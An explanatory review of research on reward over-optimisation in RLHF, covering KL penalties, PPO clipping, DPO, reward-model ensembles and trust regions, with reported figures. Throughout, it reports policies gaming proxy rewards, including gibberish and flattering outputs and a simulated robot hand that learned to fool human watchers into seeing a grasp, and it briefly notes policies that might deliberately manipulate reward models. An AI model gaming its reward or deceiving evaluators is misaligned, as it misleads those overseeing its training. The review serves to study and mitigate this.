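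Larger reward models delayed the fall. For PPO, one value of $a$ fitted every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. The predicted peak is very sensitive to $b$. With $a = 1$, for example, reducing $b$ from $1/2$ to $1/3$ would raise the peak true reward from 1.36 to 2.46 and move it from 7.4 to 55 nats. A moderately better reward model could therefore justify a much looser distance limit, which makes it hard to recommend any fixed number of nats.

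More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them gained little. Training for longer on the same data made little difference. A reward model that guessed at random would have a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models didn't cross the threshold with much less data, and noted that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results.

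The experiments also included a policy of 6 billion parameters. It gained less from training because it started from a higher true reward, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true gains was about as large. The more capable policy was no better at exploiting the reward model in this comparison, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

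### Over-optimisation with perfectly consistent raters

The labels in these experiments contained no noise, because the response that the gold model scored higher always won the comparison. There were no careless mistakes, changing standards or disagreements between raters, but true reward still fell. The proxies were smaller than the gold model and had limited data, and the policy moved towards responses unlike those in the comparisons. Together, these conditions were enough to cause over-optimisation.

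RLHF would need limits on policy updates even if raters were perfectly reliable, which is a problem for the common argument that it needs them because human feedback is noisy.

Label noise seems to bring on over-optimisation sooner, though it isn't the root cause. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. They tested both clean labels and labels with 25% flipped to imitate human disagreement. In one test they averaged the scores of five proxies and picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. True reward held up with clean labels but eventually fell with noisy ones. The five proxies also disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy.

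### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. In separate runs, they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. But true reward at a given KL divergence was about the same whatever the penalty, so the effect was like stopping an unpenalised run early.

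The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but not the true reward. A developer who looked only at proxy reward would conclude that the penalty had improved the policy.

The penalty is still useful despite these results, because few developers have a reliable measure of true reward that would let them stop training at its peak. Without one, a penalty is a convenient way to make a run settle at a chosen distance. Laidlaw and colleagues measured a large benefit from a penalty, which fits this account because their unpenalised policy had trained well past its best point. The results do challenge the idea that the penalty steers the policy towards better responses along the way, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

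Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which left the policy with clearly lower true reward than it could have reached. The effect was similar to stopping training well before true reward peaked.

Gao and colleagues remarked, without explanation, that PPO's limit on each update seemed to work better than an explicit KL penalty. This is still the clearest hint in favour of step limits, but their experiments weren't designed to test it. They used the same PPO settings throughout, so the runs with a KL penalty also had the step limit. A test would need to vary the step limit and compare true reward at equal distances from the starting policy.

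### The same curve without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that never train a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_\beta(x)$$

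The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between two responses. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy so that the model predicts the raters' choices. The policy then acts as its own reward model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of an implied KL penalty.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. They measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. The runs with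 the loosest limits did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

The formula from the PPO experiments fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so these data don't show which of the two is better. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none.

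A policy can fit the comparisons better while moving towards responses that nobody compared. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt a probability of 10% each. If training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the implied reward gap grows in favour of the preferred response, because the rejected one fell by a larger factor. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, about which the comparison contains no information.

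Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's implied penalty doesn't prevent this. Near the starting point, one part of the DPO loss pulls the policy back much as a KL penalty would. This depends on the comparisons containing responses from the current policy, but DPO normally uses a fixed set of old responses, so the pull weakens as the policy moves away. In a small example with four possible actions, they compared the direction of this pull with that of a true KL penalty. The two agreed closely when $\beta$ was large, but at small values, where the limit is most needed, they could point in opposing directions. Their remedy gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is still likely to produce.

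Tight limits also had a drawback. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implied reward they could predict from response length alone. Length predicted more of it in small models, and in models of every size that had to stay close to the reference. The researchers suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest features that raters seem to like. A strict distance limit may then reduce the total change but increase the share of it that affects crude features such as length.

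### Combining several reward models

If errors in the reward cause the fall, developers could try to correct the reward instead of restraining the policy. They could train several reward models and distrust any response on which the models disagree. Suppose five reward models give a response scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is 1, the same as if all five had scored it 1. Coste and colleagues tested two rules that are more cautious than averaging. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, here 0. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 4, so a multiplier of 0.5 gives a score of −1.

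With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to any over-optimisation. Compared with a single reward model, using five raised the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing true reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

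*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute because its three output layers share one network. In its experiments, true reward under ordinary PPO rose and then fell, as usual, and the shared-network ensemble reduced this over-optimisation.

There is also a theoretical link between this kind of caution and the KL penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the cautious reward

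$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where the second expression holds if uncertainty about the reward is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The looser the KL penalty, the more heavily training should discount uncertain responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ the variance counts five times, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it counts fifty times. Coste and colleagues used much smaller multipliers, of 0.1 and 0.5, and found that most reasonable values worked. Either the formula is more cautious than training needs to be, or the spread among five similar reward models is a poor measure of how uncertain the reward is.

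There is good evidence that the spread is a poor measure. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries and of assistant responses. For each task and model size they trained 25, five from each of five separately pretrained networks. All 25 predicted held-out human choices about equally well, but two reward models from different pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best. Reward models that shared a pretrained network were more alike and tended to make the same mistakes.

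Combining reward models built from different pretrained networks therefore worked better. When such a group chose summaries by best-of-n, they beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for a group built from one network and 85.3% for a single reward model. The comparisons were scored with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Pretraining several networks is expensive, though, and most developers have only one suitable network.

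Even the more varied groups of reward models shared some errors. After RLHF, about half of the assistant's responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. Raters had therefore shown no obvious preference for lists, and the reward models had apparently extrapolated in the same wrong direction. In a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. In a third, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

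Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As developers add reward models, the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the models' average score. Adding models averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share, just as adding raters does.

### Retraining the reward model on old labels

A second approach updates the reward model as the policy changes. Collecting new comparisons takes money and time, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old ones. The method weights each comparison by how much more likely its two responses have become under the current policy, retrains the reward model with those weights, and continues training the policy. It does this once or twice in a run, after every 100,000 training samples.

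An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset:

| Policy and task | Standard training | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
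| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 percentage points. The gains on summaries are convincingly large, but those on chat could be partly due to chance.

Much of the gain may come from changing the distance limit rather than correcting the reward. Ackermann and colleagues kept a KL penalty, but after each correction they measured it from the latest policy instead of the original one, because they expected the corrected reward model to be accurate there. In a separate comparison on summaries, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the policy move further in stages. The remaining four-point gain is based on a single run of each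 method.

The correction to the reward model was also mild. Exact weights would vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. With this change, a comparison whose responses had become a million times more likely counted less than 2% more than one whose likelihood hadn't changed.

Moving the reference point loosens the penalty overall, so they tested whether standard PPO with a weaker penalty would do as well. Tuning the penalty helped, but PPO still did worse than the full method at every distance from the original policy. The starting policy may be the wrong point to measure distance from once training is well under way.

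### Training against plausible errors

A third approach assumes that the reward model is wrong by up to some amount and looks for a policy that does well anyway. The standard version, distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the policy's reward under the worst possible errors within that limit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic and instead minimise *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same set of errors.

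In practice, their method adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. In the earlier example, a flattering answer has a proxy reward of 1.0, an accurate one 0.9 and a useless one 0. Ordinary optimisation without a limit ends up giving only the flattering answer, for a true reward of 0.6. If the reward model's errors on the three answers could add up to 1, the policy with the least worst-case regret gives the flattering answer 55% of the time and the accurate one 45%, for a true reward of 0.78. This policy hedges between the two answers with similar proxy rewards and never gives the useless one.

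Wang and colleagues prove that minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as the standard robust method if the proxy ranks every response correctly. The guarantee doesn't apply in this example, because the proxy ranks flattery above accuracy. The standard method splits its answers evenly and does slightly better than minimising regret, with a true reward of 0.8.

They tested the method on a policy with half a billion parameters, using a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. The results below give the highest true reward each method reached, measured as improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five runs. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

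| Method | Peak true reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Least worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 nats |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 nats |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 nats |
| Several reward models, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 36 nats |
| Several reward models, averaged | 0.94 | 33 nats |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 nats |

The poor results for combined reward models seem to contradict the findings of Coste and colleagues. This may be because Coste and colleagues compared true reward at the end of training, while Wang and colleagues compared its peak. A cautious reward can prevent true reward from collapsing late in training and still lower its peak. Which comparison matters more depends on whether the developer can recognise the peak.

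The regret method has no KL penalty, and Wang and colleagues describe such penalties as "a last-resort hedge". They argue that a penalty limits the damage a wrong reward can do but leaves the policy pursuing that reward within a smaller space. Their method still measures the KL divergence from the starting policy, but uses it to assume larger errors in the reward as the policy moves away. They set the initial size of those errors by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model, so a developer would need some trusted source of judgements to do the same.

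### Whether repair can replace limits

Defenders of limits can reply that every repaired reward still has errors that enough optimisation will exploit, and these experiments support them. With PPO, the cautious rules of Coste and colleagues still needed a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues used several reward models and a KL penalty, but the policy still came to exploit errors the models shared. They regard the two safeguards as complementary. Ackermann and colleagues kept a penalty but moved its reference point. Wang and colleagues found that every method could get worse if training took the policy too far.

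But the reply justifies having some limit, not one as strict as a poor reward model requires. With a better reward, Coste and colleagues could weaken the penalty by a factor of 20, and the policy improved as a result. If a developer can choose between improving the reward model and accepting the loss of performance from a strong penalty, these results favour improving the reward model. They provide little evidence about step limits, because the PPO and GRPO runs used clipping with or without a KL penalty.

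### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model's scores count as true reward only because the experiment defines them that way. The gold model is itself a reward model, and can be wrong about unusual responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice among 30,000 was a muddled answer about potholes letting water damage passing vehicles, and the gold model scored that at 0.55. Most people would see this as over-optimisation, but the experiment counts it as an improvement.

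The larger omission is the gap between what raters choose and what developers want. Gao and colleagues call this a separate source of over-optimisation that their design doesn't capture. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, which could fool a person watching the video. If a gold model has learned to make the same mistake, its high score for the deception counts as true reward. The measured fall in true reward therefore leaves out any harm from biases that the gold model shares with raters, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

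Simulated raters are also too uniform. A gold model scores every output by one fixed standard, whereas people disagree with each other and can change their minds. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random simulates careless raters, but not a minority with different values or a whole workforce that checks summaries for the wrong thing.

The choice of judge can also hide over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more cases in which further training made the policy worse. A judge that shares training data with the proxy is likely to share some of its errors, and in most gold-model experiments the judge provides all the labels used to train the proxy.

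All of these policies were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

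## Training runs with the limits removed or replaced

The strongest challenge to step limits comes from *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which found that PPO's clipping rarely took effect in RLHF and that training went slightly better without it. The paper argues that PPO guards against a kind of instability that RLHF mostly doesn't have.

### RLHF without clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues trained two open language models on public sets of human comparisons. They trained Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to chat, and Llama (7 billion) only to chat. In every combination of model and task, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average. When they switched it off for Llama, the reward hardly changed. When they also removed the probability ratios, which left a plain policy gradient, the reward rose slightly.

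The researchers then compared complete algorithms by having GPT-4 choose between each model's responses and those in the dataset. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, treats a whole response as one action and uses the average of past rewards as its baseline. RLOO, a variant, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others.

| Method | Win rate, Pythia summaries | Win rate, Pythia chat | Win rate, Llama chat |
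|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The paper reports that the plain policy gradient beat PPO's win rate by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, although its own figures for summaries differ by only 2.8. Clipping can't explain most of the gap, because removing it barely changed the reward for Llama, where the gap is largest. A likelier cause is the extra network that PPO trains to predict the final reward from a partial response. Relying more on those predictions makes the gradient less noisy, but it also lowered the reward. The PPO version of Llama also wrote replies of about 16 tokens on average, compared with 39 for the plain policy gradient and 61 for RLOO, so that run may simply have gone badly.

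Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the stability to the strong starting model. PPO was developed for agents that often start with random behaviour, whereas a language model can already write plausible text. After the first token of a response, their Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to a single next token and over 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that this concentration keeps the gradient estimates from varying much and makes destructive updates unlikely.

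But these runs still took small steps. The learning rate was one in a million, the lowest value the researchers tried, and they took only two gradient steps per batch. Clipping can't act on the first step, so an average clipping rate of 5% would mean 10% on the second. The researchers also kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for chat, and called it crucial because the text becomes less coherent without it. The experiments are good evidence that clipping is unnecessary when a low learning rate already limits each step and a penalty limits the total distance. They don't show that unconstrained optimisation is safe, because the researchers did not study over-optimisation and chose which version of each model to evaluate by its proxy reward.

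They also tested RLOO with a noisy reward by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the reward model's scores. For scale, scores in their Llama chat runs had a standard deviation of about 1.8. RLOO lost much less reward than RAFT, a method that fine-tunes the model on whichever of several responses scores highest. This makes sense because under heavy noise RAFT often learns from a response that scored highest by luck, while RLOO uses all of the responses.

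The test did not include PPO or vary the step size, so it doesn't show whether smaller steps help against noise. The noise was also unrelated to the responses' content, so it would tend to average out over many updates, unlike the mistakes of a frozen reward model.

### Runs in which the KL penalty was decisive

A year earlier, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) had called policy constraints the key to making PPO work in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with basic PPO, the reward kept rising and the training losses stabilised, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The model had drifted far from its starting point and gave longer, more predictable responses that exploited the reward model. This happened at half the learning rate that Ahmadian and colleagues used, so small steps were not enough to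 prevent it.

Zheng and colleagues found that capping the rewards or the advantages kept training stable for a while. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output directly, gave lasting stability. But runs with the entropy bonus failed when a threshold changed by just 10%. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, the responses improved considerably while the divergence from the starting model stayed close to zero. Changing the clipping range had little effect and did not provide the same stability.

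The two teams therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that clipping made little difference and considered the KL penalty essential. The constraint that Zheng and colleagues found decisive was mainly a distance limit.

Their evidence for the penalty is limited because it consists mostly of training curves. Raters compared the finished model with the supervised one, but did not compare runs with and without the penalty. The Anthropic team that trained an early assistant had also used a KL penalty and noticed little effect, though its coefficient was 0.001, fifty times smaller than theirs.

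### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

In 2025, several teams dropped the KL penalty when training models to solve mathematics problems. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that ordinary PPO worked better without the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also left it out, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move a long way from where it started. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. DAPO kept clipping but loosened it, so that training could raise a token's probability by up to 28%, instead of 20%, before clipping stopped pushing it higher. Ahmadian and colleagues had instead removed clipping and kept the KL penalty.

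Much of the difference comes from the reward, because in these runs a program checked whether the final answer was correct. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that raters saw, but an answer checker works just as well on unfamiliar solutions as on familiar ones. If the score is right everywhere, the main reason for keeping the policy close to the starting model disappears. A checker can still be wrong, for example by giving full marks for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, but its scores aren't affected by inconsistency among raters.

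Long responses also increase the KL penalty, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. A 10,000-token solution that diverges by only 0.01 nats per token is 100 nats from the starting model. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the total, as in some RLHF runs, the penalty would subtract 10 points from the reward, when a correct answer typically receives 1.

Other developers have kept the penalty for reasoning or brought it back in modified form. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps and found that a KL penalty helped keep training stable and outputs diverse. They noted that the teams that dropped the penalty had mostly started from base models, while their own starting model could already reason coherently. After a while the penalty came to dominate and learning slowed, so they periodically replaced the reference policy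 with a recent copy of the model. Ackermann and colleagues also updated the reference policy during RLHF and got better summaries. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) recommends varying the strength of the penalty by subject and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

If the reference policy is updated often enough, the penalty limits only the size of each step. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, mention that the Kimi K1.5 and K2.5 models were trained with online mirror descent, which penalises divergence from a recent policy instead of the original one. Limiting each step is probably enough when a program checks the answers, but it would offer little protection against a flawed reward model.

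### When the sampling and training software disagree

Reasoning models have also made step limits more important, for a reason unrelated to raters. Because of rounding and small differences in the code, the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The responses therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even at the first gradient step.

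Qi and colleagues tested whether training needs a trust region under these conditions. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually get all of them right. Two methods without a trust region failed despite very low learning rates. The gap between the sampling and training probabilities grew until performance collapsed. With a limit on the estimated divergence, the gap stayed small and the model came close to a perfect score.

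The limit had to be measured from the original probabilities, the ones used to sample the tokens. Many open-source implementations instead recompute these probabilities with the training software and limit the change from the recomputed values. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1, which hides the mismatch. When Qi and colleagues switched their stable method to the recomputed probabilities, it collapsed too. Using the original probabilities also saves about 25% of the training cost, because nothing has to be recomputed.

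They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates that lowered the probability of a token from a low-scoring response once that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. The blocked updates were at most 0.5% of the total. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising tokens the model considers likely damages what it has already learned. A limit can therefore matter a great deal even if it rarely takes effect, so the 5% figure from Ahmadian and colleagues is not by itself a good reason to drop clipping. Their finding that removing it did no harm is better evidence.

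Response length may partly explain why removing the step limit caused a collapse in one case and not in the other. The chat replies in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, while reasoning models often write thousands. In theory, the error from changing the policy grows with the square of the response length, so a change that is harmless in a short reply may be harmful in a long solution.

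Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region is essential even at very low learning rates. Later results from Yao and colleagues, including Qi, suggest this is slightly too strong. Yao's team tested models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters in six settings. Training without a trust region sometimes did very well, and a poorly designed limit was sometimes worse than none. But without a trust region, accuracy eventually dropped in three of the six settings, most clearly on AIME problems, where it fell from 25% to 17%.

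Two of their settings used 8-bit numbers for some or all calculations, which is faster but increases the mismatch. Methods that limit probability ratios, including standard clipping, often collapsed in these settings before reaching a reasonable score. Developers can also reduce the mismatch itself by using more precise numbers or by making the two programs calculate in exactly the same way, though this can slow training or tie them to particular software.

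These collapses are good evidence for limiting policy updates, but the rewards in these runs were checked by a program, so human disagreement and mistakes did not cause the collapses.

### Better step limits than clipping

Standard clipping depends only on the probability ratio of the sampled token, so it limits changes to rare tokens more tightly than changes to common ones. Four recent methods are designed to limit policy changes more accurately.

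Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, calculate the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities at each token. If it exceeds the limit, they replace the new distribution with a blend of the two:

$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{old}}^{\,\eta/(1+\eta)}\;\pi_{\text{new}}^{\,1/(1+\eta)}$$

They choose $\eta$ so that the blend lies exactly at the limit. Suppose the old policy gave yes and no 50% each and an update would make yes 90% likely. With $\eta = 1$, the blend gives yes 75%, which is 0.13 nats from the old policy, compared with 0.37 for the full update. A token that has moved too far still contributes to learning, whereas clipping would discard its signal. Because a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, the method uses only the few most likely ones, usually five to ten, which together hold about 99.999% of the probability.

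The replacement that Qi and colleagues proposed, called DPPO, blocks an update when the token's distribution has already moved too far and the update would move it further. In its simplest version, it measures only the change in the sampled token's own probability. Yao and colleagues object that this prevents further movement without undoing what has already happened. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the update by

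$$1 - \frac{|\pi - \mu|}{\delta}$$

when the token is moving away from its old probability $\mu$. The push weakens as the change approaches $\delta$ and reverses beyond it. (The paper gives the threshold as 12.5 in the main experiments. A probability can't change by more than 1, so taken literally the push would never reverse, and the number is probably a coefficient rather than $\delta$ itself.)

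*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps clipping but calculates a different range for each token from a common limit on KL divergence. With its usual limit of 0.05 nats, a token with a probability of 8% can rise to about 19% before clipping takes effect, compared with 9.6% under standard clipping. A token at 80% can rise to about 90%, compared with 96%. Unlike DAPO, BandPO also penalises KL divergence from the reference policy, to keep the text coherent.

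| Method | Models tested | Result compared with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| TROLL | Several families, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | Usually 3 to 10 points better on mathematics, 7 to 18 on code |
| DPPO | Mainly Qwen3, 8 and 30 billion | Faster and more stable in all five large experiments |
| BandPO | Qwen and Llama models, 1.5 to 8 billion | 2.4 to 4.4 points better on average in three mathematics competitions |
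| DRPO | Qwen models, 1.5 to 35 billion | Matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings |

The gains in stability are the most convincing result. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using GSPO, a variant of GRPO, with clipping, training diverged and the success rate ended at zero. When they replaced the clipping with TROLL, the model reached about 71% on held-out problems. Adding TROLL to GPG, a policy-gradient method without clipping, also removed the instability they had seen. TROLL and clipping restrained roughly the same number of tokens, so the improvement doesn't come from a stricter limit overall. In the large DPPO experiments, the methods Qi and colleagues compared with DPPO often became unstable or collapsed. DPPO was stable even on a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, without the technique developers normally use to stabilise such models.

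The gains in score are less certain. On a broader set of mathematics tests, TROLL's effect on Qwen3-8B ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 8.3, depending on the training algorithm and excluding GSPO. BandPO's smallest average gain was 2.4 points over standard clipping, but only 0.8 over DAPO's looser version. The two AIME exams set each year have only 30 problems in total, and Li and colleagues appear to have compared different limits on the same competitions they used for their main results. Each method also did best in the paper that proposed it. DPPO was the most successful method in its own paper, but often learned more slowly than DRPO in the later DRPO paper.

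Almost all of these tests used rewards that a program can check. The main exception is a pair of RLHF experiments in which Qi and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters against a learned reward model. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final value. They take this as evidence that DPPO works with noisy rewards, although over-optimisation would also raise the proxy reward. More reassuringly, the smaller model won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of chat responses, with or without an adjustment for length. However, the judge on that test is another language model, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

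### What the limits cost

Clipping limits relative change, so a token's permitted rise is proportional to its current probability. A token at 8% can gain 1.6 percentage points before clipping takes effect, while one at 80% can gain 16. A fixed range wide enough to let the first token rise by 40 points would put no limit on the second. Rare tokens matter because, together, they are sampled often. In text from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the sampled tokens had a probability of 1% or less.

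Qi and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by switching it off only for tokens with a probability below 10%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters then learned considerably faster. Removing the limits on both increases and decreases in these tokens' probabilities worked best. Removing only the limit on increases kept the output varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the limit on decreases made early learning much faster, but the output later lost its variety and the model's score dropped.

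Clipping seems to cause some loss of variety. Li and colleagues found that, early in training, up to 60% of clipping stopped tokens with a probability below 20% from becoming more likely. Over the same period, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, fell sharply. It ended at around 0.02 nats with standard clipping and 0.2 nats with BandPO. If every token were a choice between two options, 0.02 nats would mean picking one of them 99.7% of the time, and 0.2 nats about 95%. A policy that nearly always makes the same choice has few alternatives left to learn from. BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall, so this loss comes from how standard clipping treats rare tokens rather than from step limits in general.

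Loosening a limit does not always help either. When Li and colleagues widened BandPO's range for common tokens, the average score fell for all four models. Becker and colleagues found that a tighter KL limit slowed learning without changing the final result, while a looser one lowered the success rate. If this result holds more widely, a step limit that is too tight is safer than one that is too loose, at least for a developer who can train for longer.

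A tight distance limit has a different drawback, which more training can't fix. Zheng and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model but lowered the reward it reached. This is a real loss only if the extra reward reflects better responses, and in their runs without a penalty it did not.

Clipping can push the policy in a consistent direction even when the reward is pure noise. If rewards are random, the upward and downward pushes on each token should roughly cancel. The upper limit cuts short some of the upward pushes, mostly on rare tokens, which makes the policy less varied, while the lower limit makes it more varied. Li and colleagues cite research showing that the upper limit has the stronger effect when the two are the same size, so the policy gradually loses variety and drifts towards what the model already tends to say.

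## Evidence from human raters and deployed assistants

Human ratings are expensive, so people have rarely judged policies at several distances from the same starting point. The main exception is an early paper on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). In one experiment, the researchers used PPO to train several policies against the same reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written themselves.

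### Quality at increasing distances

Light optimisation improved the summaries. As a weaker penalty let the policies move further, the reward model predicted more improvement, but raters liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences. One post was by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics. A policy with a KL divergence of 250 summarised it as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a rude plea for change. Its summaries of unrelated posts used many of the same phrases and misspellings. Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries still gave the rough gist.

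The raters could see that the summaries were bad, so the main fault lay in the reward model. It was trained on a fairly small number of comparisons between ordinary summaries, none of which resembled these. A tighter distance limit would have helped, because the policies with stronger penalties wrote better summaries. This is the most direct human evidence for a distance limit, although it covers only one task and an early version of the reward model. It doesn't test step limits, because the researchers varied only the KL penalty.

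Stiennon and colleagues also found over-optimisation with ROUGE, a score that uses no rater judgements and measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. When they generated more and more summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE always gives the same summary the same score, but it measures the wrong thing, so it was a riskier target than a reward learned from inconsistent people.

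The reward model also favoured longer summaries more than people did. Raters made small edits to improve some summaries, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this bias. The trained policy wrote longer summaries, but length explained only part of its success. Raters preferred its summaries to the originals about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length.

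In runs that used a sentiment classifier in place of human raters, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the KL penalty that limits its distance from the starting model. The policy responded to different story openings with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output only made the gibberish more varied. Inconsistent human ratings did not cause this, because the classifier's score was the goal by definition.

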